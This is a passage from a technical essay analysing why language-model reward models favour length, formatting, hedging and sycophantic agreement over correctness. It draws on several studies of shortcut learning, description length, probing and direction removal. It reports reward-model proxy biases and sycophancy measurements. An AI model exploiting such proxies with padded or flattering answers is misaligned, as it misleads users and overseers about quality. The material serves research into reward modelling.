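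More data didn't help, as the theorem predicts. But the shortcut was a better guide to quality than the causal features. Even the average of ten causal readings would have an error of about 0.32 if the errors were independent, roughly twice the noise in the shortcut. The best possible predictor of these labels would therefore also rely on the shortcut, and would fail when its relationship to quality reversed. The test shows strong and persistent reliance on the shortcut, but it doesn't show that any of this reliance is excessive.

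### When a model reads quality imperfectly

Reward models are in a similar position. They have to infer quality from text, and they often get it wrong. Suppose that a network's reading of quality equals the true quality plus a random error with variance s². Quality and length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is c. The best estimate of quality is then a weighted sum of the reading and the length, with weights in the ratio

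weight on length / weight on read quality = s²c / (1 − c²).

Length supplies a second, independent hint about quality, which helps only if the reading contains errors (s² > 0). The table uses a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality. If values are normally distributed and annotators always choose the better response, the longer response wins about 60% of pairs at this correlation, which is within the range that Singhal and colleagues found.

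| Noise variance s² | Weight on length | Weight on read quality | Ratio | Correlation of score with length | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 76% |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 2.97 | 0.72 | 64% |

The weight on length never rises above 0.3. The ratio grows mainly because the ideal learner gives less weight to a noisier reading. In the last row, its scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length and rank 64% of pairs correctly. The WebGPT reward model had the same correlation and an accuracy of 61.5%. The results are this close by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen here, but they show that a model can produce such results without relying too much on length.

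A reward model that fails a conflict test doesn't necessarily rely too much on length either. Suppose the shorter response is better by one standard deviation and the other is longer by two. On average, the ideal learner scores the better response 0.16 higher when s² = 1, but 0.45 lower when s² = 9. It makes this mistake because such pairs are rare in its training data, where the longer response is usually better.

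A stronger correlation makes the effect much larger. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to choose between two hotels described in prose. The correct choice depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities, but details such as the size of the lobby had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. With c = 0.99, the formula gives the proxy cue about five times the weight of the quality reading even when s² is only 0.1. A small model that can't work out a hotel's value precisely from a paragraph therefore has good reason to rely on details such as lobby size.

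Whether such reliance is excessive depends on what information the ideal predictor has. The optimal classifier of Hermann and colleagues has direct access to both hidden values, so their measure counts reliance on the shortcut as excessive even when it arises because the network extracts the core cue poorly. In that case, an ideal predictor limited to the network's noisy readings would rely on the shortcut just as much. Comparing the network with the first predictor shows what a better network could achieve with the same text, while comparing it with the second shows how well training used the information this network could extract.

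If noisy readings of quality were the whole explanation, larger reward models should depend less on style, because they measure quality more accurately. The RM-Bench results reported earlier show little sign of this, since the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs hardly changed with model size. That gap is only a rough guide to how much weight a model puts on style, but its persistence makes it more plausible that the labels themselves reward style.

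### When the labels themselves reward length

Some preference labels don't come from anyone's judgement of the responses. Developers sometimes have a larger and a smaller model answer each prompt and mark the larger model's response as chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a style feature alone then predicts the label:

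accuracy = 1/2 + half the difference between the two models' rates of using the feature.

The chosen response is always the larger model's, so the label records which model wrote the response. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 40%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response with 70% accuracy. An ideal predictor would therefore use style to recognise which model wrote each response, even if it could judge quality perfectly.

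Averages over a whole dataset can hide how well length predicts preference within each type of prompt. If the longer response wins 65% of mathematics pairs and 35% of chat pairs, and the two groups are the same size, it wins 50% overall and length appears useless. A model that recognises the type of prompt can still use length by favouring longer responses in mathematics and shorter ones in chat. An ideal learner could therefore rely on length more than an overall figure like 55.7% suggests.

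Using more models to write the responses weakens the link between style and preference, because the preferred response no longer always has the same style. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B with DPO on responses from many models, ranked by a language-model judge. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 percentage points. With responses from a single pair of models, the average change was −0.14 points. The judge could account for some of that difference, but adding more response-writing models without a judge also recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested.

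People may also simply like longer answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, first published as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), looked for this preference in Arena's votes. Arena ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model that gives each one a strength. The analysis added terms for the difference in length and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists. It divided the length difference by the combined length, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as a difference of 0.02, and 20 against 40 as 0.33.

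Length affected votes much more than the formatting features did. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. So voters tended to choose the longer response even after the analysis allowed for each chatbot's strength.

A chatbot's strength is an average over many prompts, though, and its responses vary in quality. Li and colleagues point out that writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and their adjustment would count that gain as an effect of length. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later adjustment for emotional tone, has the same limitation, since better answers may also have a more positive tone.

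In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji ran a more direct test, in which crowd workers, experts and language models compared machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers containing factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. This ordering is hard to defend when the longer answer is false, even though a short answer may leave out something the reader needs. A reward model that predicted such judgements perfectly would still favour length.

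An ideal predictor of labels should reproduce the annotators' preference for length, but an ideal judge of quality should favor longer responses only as far as the extra words help the reader. Calling length spurious assumes that the extra words don't help.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the text of a response from what it conveys. They describe a response's quality as the sum of its desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and its information mass, which they measure as conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and also judged them against its ordinary answers.

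Answers repeated three times were much longer but added no information, and they won less than half the time. Answers that GPT-4 padded with broad, unrelated details also lost heavily. Answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. An instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. The judge therefore didn't reward length alone, and a correction that removed every effect of length would also remove credit for useful content.

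The experiment doesn't settle how much of that content was useful. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, and a list of irrelevant facts can be very unpredictable. Also, the judge was a language model, and Hu and colleagues give an example in which it preferred a long answer about an offensive tweet while people preferred a short one.

A comparison with human votes suggests that this was not an isolated case. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' responses against a baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and predicts what they would have been if both responses had been equally long. This adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet adjust for style, so its ranking still reflected any preference voters had for length. Even so, removing the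 judge's length preference entirely brought the rankings closer, which suggests that length influenced the judge considerably more than it influenced the voters.

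## Do reward models follow length because it is a simpler function?

A function can be simple because it takes few bits to state, or because its output seldom changes when one word of the input changes. Checking whether a response has an odd or even number of commas is simple only in the first way, since the rule takes one line to state but adding or removing any comma changes the answer. Preferring the longer response is simple in both ways, so a network biased towards either kind of simplicity might learn it.

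### The rule with the shortest total description

Suppose Alice has a set of preference pairs with their labels, and Bob has the same pairs without labels. Alice can send Bob the labels directly, using one bit each. Alternatively, she can send a rule that predicts the labels, followed by the bits Bob needs to correct the rule's errors. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines this as a two-part code, in which Alice picks the rule that gives the smallest total length. A long rule reduces the total only if it shortens the corrections by more than its own length.

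If the rule gives the actual label probability p, describing that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.51 bits when it is 0.7 and 1.74 bits when it is 0.3. The training loss of a reward model is the same quantity with a natural logarithm, so lowering the loss also shortens the description of the labels.

Marty and colleagues average this cost over datasets of N examples and drop the part that is the same for every rule. What remains is

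total cost = L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and D is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. Suppose that a length rule has costs L₁ and D₁, and that a quality rule takes longer to state but predicts better, so that L₂ is larger than L₁ and D₂ is smaller than D₁. Setting the two totals equal gives the dataset size at which the better choice changes:

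N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

If the quality rule takes 1,000 more bits to state and saves 0.1 bits per label, N* is 10,000, and the quality rule gives the shorter total only when there are more pairs than that. If the length rule were both shorter and more accurate, no amount of data would favour the quality rule.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks switch rules where this formula predicts. They trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits as below 5 or not. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the correct label, while its colour did so in 75% of images. Colour is the simpler cue, so the formula predicts that a network will use colour when trained on few images and shape when trained on many.

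In the other experiment, random label errors meant that shape predicted the label with only 85% accuracy. Colour alone did not predict the label, because red went with high digits in half the images and with low digits in the rest. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 patterns, which indicated whether red went with high or low digits in that image. A network that memorised all the patterns could predict every label from pattern and colour, but this rule takes many bits to state.

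In both experiments, the networks changed cues at about the dataset sizes that the formula predicted. In the second, they relied mostly on shape, the cue that the researchers intended, at intermediate sizes. With more data, they moved to patterns and colour because shape was no longer the best predictor.

The researchers then varied the noise in the cues and the number of patterns. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The main difference was that the formula predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks shifted gradually and used both cues for a while.

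Marty and colleagues calculated L for each rule by training networks on images in which only one cue predicted the label. They added up how much worse the predictions were during learning than at the end, so a rule that a network learns from few examples gets a small L.

This makes the result weaker evidence for description length than the correlation suggests. It shows that the speed at which a network learns each cue alone predicts which cue it will use when they compete. A cue that the network can easily extract would get a small L even if it took many lines of code to write down. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and started from random weights, so they had none of the knowledge that a reward model gets from pretraining.

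### How many bits length saves on WebGPT

The same calculation applies to preference data. Without a rule, Alice needs one bit to send each label. On WebGPT, a rule that picks the longer response is right 55.7% of the time. If Alice gives the longer response that probability, she needs an average of 0.991 bits per label. This saves about 0.009 bits per pair, or 184 bits over the 19,600 pairs. If the rule took more than 184 bits to state, Alice would use fewer bits by sending the labels without it.

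A hypothetical quality rule that is right 70% of the time saves 0.119 bits per pair, or about 2,330 bits in all. The quality rule therefore gives a shorter total than the length rule unless it takes about 2,140 more bits to state. At eight bits per character, that difference is about 268 characters, or two or three sentences.

The table extends the calculation to the other datasets of Singhal and colleagues. The last column shows how much a rule would save if it matched the accuracy of their trained reward model and gave every prediction the same confidence.

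| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy of length rule | Bits saved by length rule | Accuracy of reward model | Bits saved at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 55.7% | 184 | 61.5% | 755 |
| Synthetic dialogues | 40,000 | 63.1% | 2,000 | 80% | 11,100 |
| Stack Exchange | 100,000 | 59.6% | 2,680 | 70% | 11,900 |

On WebGPT, the reward model's rule could take up to about 570 more bits to state than the length rule before its total became longer. That margin is over 9,000 bits on each of the other two datasets. This fits the finding that scores correlated most strongly with length on WebGPT, but it doesn't explain why the correlation was higher for the dialogues than for Stack Exchange. The comparison is also partly circular, because a reward model's accuracy depends on what it learned.

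A network can also use length and quality together. If it judges quality imperfectly, length can still improve its predictions, and adding length to the quality rule takes few bits. Suppose the addition takes 20 bits and saves 0.005 bits per pair. It then shortens the total description length once there are more than 4,000 pairs, and it keeps doing so however large the dataset becomes. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate rules each use separate cues, while a real learner may blend several. So a preference for short descriptions could explain why a reward model picks up length early, but it gives no reason to expect the model to drop length later if length still helps predict the labels.

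### What a pretrained network can state cheaply

The number of bits in a rule depends on the language used to state it. In English, "choose the longer response" and "choose the better response" each have 26 characters, or 208 bits at eight bits per character. But a reader who doesn't already know what makes a response better would also need a definition of "better", which could be very long.

A neural network's architecture and starting weights set the language for describing functions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes this precise by giving shorter codes to functions that a larger share of the possible weight settings produce. If one setting in 1,024 produces a function to within some tolerance, specifying that function takes about 10 bits. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining similarly shortens the description of complex rules, because the network has already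 learned much of the structure they depend on. That would explain why RoBERTa followed grammatical rules over surface ones only after extensive pretraining.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) show in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* how short a rule can be when the network has already learned the task. They adapted guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe prompts and responses, by training a few numbers and storing them at low precision. The most compact version uses one new number for each of the 32 layers in an eight-billion-parameter guard model. These numbers take two bits each and share a 16-bit scaling factor, for a total of 80 bits. Across five guard models and four benchmarks, adaptations of this type remained competitive in accuracy with larger ones.

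If a quality rule took only 80 bits more than the length rule, the switching point would be about 730 pairs, based on the WebGPT figures. But the 80 bits encode only an adjustment to a model already trained to judge safety. A reward model usually starts from a more general language model. That model may represent "helpful" well and still be unable to check a proof, and no short instruction will give it that ability.

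Unless someone measures how complex each rule is, the simplicity explanation can fit almost any result, because whichever rule the model follows can be called the simpler one afterwards. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that works for pretrained networks. It adds up the bits needed to encode each training label just before the network learns from it, then subtracts the bits needed to encode the same number of new labels using the final network. If 1,000 labels take 950 bits during training and 1,000 new labels would take 880 bits afterwards, the network has absorbed 70 bits.

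Donoway and colleagues use this measure to tell whether training draws out an ability that a network already has or teaches it a new one. Researchers could apply it to two reward models, one trained on pairs in which only length predicts the label and the other on pairs in which only correctness does. The measure would give each rule a value that researchers could not adjust afterward.

### Does more data move reward models towards quality?

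If quality predicts the labels better than length but takes more bits to describe, training on more preference pairs should shift a reward model towards quality. Moya and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat as their training set grew, but this doesn't contradict the claim, because their shortcut was the better predictor and more data wouldn't shift a model away from it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *WorldPM*. They trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using votes as labels and each pair only once. They measured the loss on three sets of pairs with misleading responses, which contained inserted errors or were well written but off-topic or incomplete. This loss fell steadily for models of every size as the training data grew. The models also became more neutral towards style. Wang, Lin and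 colleagues conclude that such weaknesses may come from too little training data.

The change is in the predicted direction, but its timing doesn't suggest a single switch. If length predicts these votes about as well as in the smaller Stack Exchange dataset, a rule that is right 70% of the time would save about 1.4 million bits more than the length rule over 15 million pairs. Any such rule that fits in 170 kilobytes should have replaced the length rule by then. The steady improvement looks more like a series of increasingly detailed rules. Marty and colleagues also allow for this, since a network can learn a crude version of a cue before the full one.

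The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. But a drop in loss can't show which cue the model started or stopped using.

Other results in the same study are harder to attribute to the amount of data. On tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, loss fell consistently only for the larger models. Larger models may be able to encode a correctness rule in fewer bits, or smaller ones may be unable to recognise correct answers at all. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear improvement. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to style preferences in the test labels. Because the models saw each pair only once, more data also meant more training steps, so a cue that is merely slow to learn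 would produce the same trend.

### Sensitivity to single tokens

A function's sensitivity on a string of bits is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of a given length. Parity, which tests whether the number of ones is even, has a sensitivity of 101 on every 101-bit string. Majority, which tests whether there are more ones than zeros, has an average sensitivity of about 8 at that length, because in 84% of the strings no single flip changes the output.

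*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) found early evidence that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, favour functions of low sensitivity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offered an explanation by proving that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must be in a very steep part of the loss landscape, where a slight change in the weights makes the fit much worse.

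Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The transformers they trained failed to learn parity, which has no such strings, but reliably learned majority, which has a great many. Preferring the longer response resembles majority, since both depend on a count.

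Text needs a different measure because a word can't be flipped like a bit. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the numerical representation of one token at a time and record how often the predicted class changes. On a task of recognising paraphrases, the rate was 0.15 for an LSTM, an older kind of network, and 0.002 for a transformer based on RoBERTa. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, it was 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.03 for the transformer. The researchers trained both networks from random weights, so the comparison tests the effect of architecture without pretraining.

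Another of their experiments is closer to the competition between length and quality. They built sequences with two groups of tokens, either of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. The smaller group consisted of decisive tokens, which all pointed to the correct label. In the larger group, most tokens did. When there were three decisive tokens and the larger group was split 3 to 2, so that changing one token could overturn the majority, a small transformer followed the decisive tokens. When there was only one decisive token and the larger group was split 12 to 5, the transformer followed the majority. In both versions, it used the cue that was less likely to change if a single token changed.

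### Length, correctness and tone

Length has almost the lowest sensitivity a cue can have, since swapping one word barely affects it. But changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, such as writing 46 when the answer is 48. The RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat fits this contrast, since the one-word error made the answer wrong but barely changed its score.

Correctness is less sensitive on average than this suggests, though. Most words in a solution can change without affecting the answer, and a response with two separate errors stays wrong whichever single word changes. Correctness therefore has zero sensitivity on many inputs, so the proof about parity doesn't rule it out. A bias towards low sensitivity may make correctness harder to learn, but it doesn't make learning it impossible. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on arithmetic recognised most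 correct solutions when the lengths were similar.

Tone is a bigger problem for this explanation. Deleting "not" turns "I'm not entirely sure" into a statement of confidence, so a network that avoids depending on single tokens should give such phrases little weight. Yet Fein and colleagues found that hedging a correct answer sharply reduced accuracy. Bold text poses the same problem, because it depends on a few asterisks. Description length fits these cues better, since a short list of phrases or symbols is enough to detect them.

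Average sensitivity may also be the wrong measure for pretrained models. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) estimated how much each token in a 256-token input influences GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa. Only 5 to 10 tokens had a large influence. The first and last tokens had the most, so some of this concentration comes from position rather than meaning. Still, a model with low average sensitivity can depend heavily on a few tokens, so a hedging phrase could lower a response's score.

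Low sensitivity seems to matter most when two rules predict the labels about equally well. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings with random errors in the input. They chose a target function for which a much less sensitive function was nearly as accurate on the noisy data, and the transformers learned the less sensitive one. Penalizing low sensitivity let them learn the target, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. In another test, where the simpler function was much more accurate than the target on the noisy data, the penalty generally didn't help.

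Noise in the input also changes which rule predicts best. For a random function of many bits, flipping one bit changes the output half the time. If each input bit has a 25% chance of being wrong, flipping one bit changes the best predictor's output only about 30% of the time, according to a formula that Peters and colleagues derive. Similarly, a reward model that often misreads individual words or digits may do best to rely on properties spread over the whole response, such as length, even if it has no built-in preference for simple functions.

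## Do reward models follow length because it is easier to extract?

The availability explanation is that a network may favour a less predictive cue if the better one is harder to extract from its input, even if the network has no general bias towards simple functions. In 2023, Hermann and colleagues tested this on their artificial data by varying a cue's availability separately from its predictivity.

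### Amplification and nesting

Each example combined a core cue and a shortcut. The researchers could amplify either cue, giving it a larger share of the input, or nest it under random nonlinear layers. Amplification represents repetition as well as size, because a cue that appears in many places also takes up more of the input.

The main network had eight layers and trained on 3,200 examples. When each cue pointed to the right class 90% of the time, the network relied more on the more amplified one. With 64 times the amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even though the shortcut was right only 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the core cue. In a separate experiment with equal amplification, networks relied more on a cue under few nonlinear layers than on one under many.

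Deeper networks showed more of this bias, while networks with purely linear units showed almost none. The linear result may not carry over to a reward model, because its linear scoring layer sits on top of a deep pretrained network. Hermann and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with bird photographs, training only a linear layer on top of a frozen image network. The classifier still relied on the background, though less when the researchers shrank the background or removed patches of it. A linear layer can therefore pick up a bias from pretrained features.

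### How much amplification would length need?

Hermann and colleagues also derived how predictivity and amplification trade off, using a tool called the neural tangent kernel. The kernel takes two inputs and gives the amount by which a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. They proved that amplification creates no bias in a linear network. A wide network with one hidden layer of standard nonlinear units (ReLUs) should be more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

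amplification × m,

where m is the distance, in standard deviations, between the cue's average value in a class and the boundary between the classes. A cue that is right 90% of the time has an m of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has an m of 1.04. The weaker cue therefore needs only 1.24 times the amplification of the stronger one to have more influence.

By the same formula, m is about 0.14 for length on WebGPT, where the longer response won 55.7% of pairs, and 0.52 for a quality cue that is right 70% of the time. Length would therefore overtake quality if it were amplified about 3.7 times as much, far less than the factor of 64 in the experiment. This estimate is rough, because the proof assumes very little variation within each class and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. The proof also does not cover pretrained language models.

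The kernel can also be used to measure availability in real data. It breaks a network's output into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, and training fits those with larger eigenvalues faster. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) defines a cue's availability as how closely it lines up with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues. The paper found that shortcut cues in image datasets were more available than the intended cues but predicted the labels less well.

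Their analysis also finds shortcut bias in linear networks, where Hermann and colleagues found almost none. Suppose that the training examples form clusters whose centres lie at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. The trained network then gives the direction of each cluster a weight of size

share of examples / (variance + share of examples).

If one cluster holds 45% of the examples and another holds 5%, and the variance within clusters is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If the variance is only 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The difference in weights therefore depends on the variance within clusters, which Hermann and colleagues assume is tiny in their proof.

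However, these weights are also optimal for a linear predictor on the same data and loss. The larger cluster gets more weight partly because it is more common, so the kernel measure doesn't separate availability from the statistics of the training set here. Preference data may have a similar imbalance, because two responses nearly always differ in length but only some pairs contain an error that a network could detect.

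### What can a language model read before reward training?

Both of Hermann and colleagues' factors seem to favour length. Every token adds to a response's length, so the evidence for length is spread across the whole response. A reward model also computes its score at the last token, whose position depends directly on how much text came before.

Checking correctness takes more steps than measuring length. To check the claim that 12 boxes of 4 pens hold 46 pens, a network has to find the two numbers, multiply them, compare 48 with 46, and carry the result to the last token. A standard reward model has to do all this in a single pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps. Formatting and hedging should be easier to detect, because a few tokens or phrases are enough to identify them.

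Researchers can test such guesses with a linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's internal state. The layer that produces a reward score also computes a weighted sum, so if a probe can predict a property from the state at the last token, reward training could use that property with little change to the network.

Length is easy to extract. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well language models follow instructions about length, probed each layer of Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token of a response, the length was already readable in the early layers. Predicting the length from the first token took deeper layers, since the model hadn't yet written the response. *How Much is Left?* (2026) probed instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the number of tokens still to come. On ordinary text, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of a statistical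 baseline's. A reward model needs only the length of the text already written, which is easier to read than the length still to come.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) likewise treats hedging, the uncertainty a model expresses in words, as a single linear feature.

The evidence on correctness is more mixed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on a language model's state just after it read a trivia question. The probes predicted whether the model would answer correctly, including on other sets of knowledge questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for 444 programming tasks. But the length of the task description alone predicted success better than chance, so the researchers had to remove its linear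 effect from all 2,560 numbers in the state to tell what else the probe relied on.

These probes mainly detect whether the model can answer a question, whereas a reward model needs to distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) comes closer by looking at a model's state as it reads each option in a multiple-choice question. The states showed patterns consistent with a separation between correct and incorrect options. However, these were easy science questions with short options, and a subtle error in a long solution may produce a much weaker signal.

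A probe for correctness may also fail outside the task it was built for. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes for truthfulness transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. If there is no single direction for correctness, a reward model has to learn several, while one direction for length may work for every type of prompt.

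So length appears to be more available than correctness, but the evidence comes from separate studies with different models and measures. None of them probes for formatting. The most direct test of the availability explanation would be to compare length with correctness in the same base model and then train a reward model from it, but none of the studies does this.

### Does readability before training predict use afterwards?

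Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this link outside reward models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They proposed that whether a fine-tuned language model uses a feature depends on how easily a probe can extract the feature after pretraining and how much evidence the training data gives for or against using it.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on policies. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the target was a rating above six. A second feature, the word "review" before the rating, appeared in the same prompts as the target. The researchers could then add prompts that paired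 "review" with a low rating, which gave the model evidence against relying on the word.

They measured how easy each feature was to extract by the number of bits a probe needed to learn it. For a pretrained network, this measure makes availability hard to distinguish from description length. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the misleading one, the more often the policy followed the target when the two disagreed.

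Harder targets also needed more training prompts that contradicted the misleading feature. With the easiest target, the policy did well on prompts that had only that feature, even without any such training prompts. In other tasks, 1%, 5% or 50% of the training prompts had to contradict it. The task that needed 50% was based on counting whitespace, so a count is not always easy for a language model to extract. The claim that length is easy to extract therefore has to rest on probes of actual models rather than on how simple length seems to people.

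More recent evidence comes from *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), which tested eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Mehri and Schütze took facts that the models had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on some of the places and checked whether it gave the right words for the others. It could do this only by using what it had already learned about continents.

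Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers. Across 70 kinds of fact, the probe's accuracy correlated with later success at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for four other factors, including how well the model could recall the facts. The probe used only the 16 directions in which the model's states varied most, so its accuracy was high for facts that were both linear and prominent. These properties resemble low nesting and high amplification.

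This suggests how a reward model could ignore correctness even when its base model can answer the question. The base model may not represent the answer in a form that fine-tuning can build on. Mehri and Schütze found that linear structure helps a model to generalise, but they gave their models only one rule that explained the labels. They therefore didn't test whether a model follows the more linear of two competing cues.

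### Removing a direction from a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues worked from the other end, by removing cues from reward models that had finished training. To find the direction for length, they gave the reward model pairs of correct arithmetic solutions, one verbose and one concise. For each solution they recorded the model's final internal state, just before the layer that produces the score. They subtracted the average state for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones and scaled the difference to length 1. If p is the resulting direction and h is the state for a new response, the corrected state is

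h − (p · h) p.

For example, suppose the state has only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first number lies along the length direction. The corrected state is 0 and 4. If the reward layer weights them by 0.2 and 0.5, the score falls from 2.6 to 2.0 because the first number no longer contributes 0.6.

This largely removed the length effect in arithmetic. The AllenAI model's accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise ones barely changed. DeBERTa had favoured verbose solutions, and its accuracy with them fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as with concise ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point.

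The same method worked for hedging. Before the correction, models lost between 9.4 and 30.6 points of accuracy when the correct answer was hedged. Afterwards, the loss was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The results were less uniform for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. The method cut this bias sharply in DeBERTa but hardly changed it in some of the newer models.

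Removing a direction worked less well for sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues test as agreement with an answer the user suggests. On one set of questions, removing the agreement direction from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model cut its agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But agreement with right suggestions, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A user's suggestion is sometimes useful evidence, and removing the direction reduces useful agreement as well as harmful agreement.

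The last bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.37. They argue that a single direction can't capture this preference, because it depends on the prompt and is mixed up with the content of the response.

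To check their division of biases into simple and complex, they trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of responses, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The table gives the range across the five reward models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Groups to separate | Before removal | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise solutions | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
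| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answers in different positions | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Responses in different models' styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong and right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Style is harder to separate than length even before any direction is removed. Removing one direction brings the separation close to chance, as it does for position. The test therefore shows that style has a weaker linear trace, rather than one spread over many directions.

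In both groups of the agreement test, the response agrees with the user, and the groups differ in whether the user's suggestion is right. The row can therefore also be read as a test of correctness, and a linear classifier does much worse on it than on length in the same reward models. This is the closest these studies come to comparing correctness and length directly, though the models had already undergone reward training. The classifier also had to find one boundary for all questions, while a reward model only has to rank responses to the same question.

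### Why easy removal is weak evidence

A cue that is easy to remove after training wasn't necessarily easy to extract before it. If a cue helps predict the labels, reward training may gather it into a single direction, because the final layer can use only a weighted sum. Fein and colleagues probed only finished reward models, so their results can't show which directions existed before training.

Across their models, how easily length can be read from a model's states also doesn't predict how much its rewards depend on length. DeBERTa had the strongest correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, at 0.61, yet length was hardest to read from its states. In the four newer models, length was almost perfectly readable, but the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.47. A network can represent length clearly and give it little weight. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias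 Substitution* that optimisation may shift to correlated cues when one is removed, so successfully removing a cue doesn't prove that a reward model has stopped using proxies.

The complex biases count against any rule that a network uses only the simplest cue. The five reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer, and all five responded to the style of particular language models. They learned these cues even though they could also use length and formatting. A cue's availability might instead determine how much weight it gets, so that a network can adopt many cues at once, including less available ones that help predict the labels.

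A cue that is hard to remove may still have been easy to extract. Sycophancy may be an example. To detect agreement, a network only has to match the answer in the response to the answer in the user's message, and transformers are good at matching text. Sycophancy may instead be hard to remove because it overlaps with something useful.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

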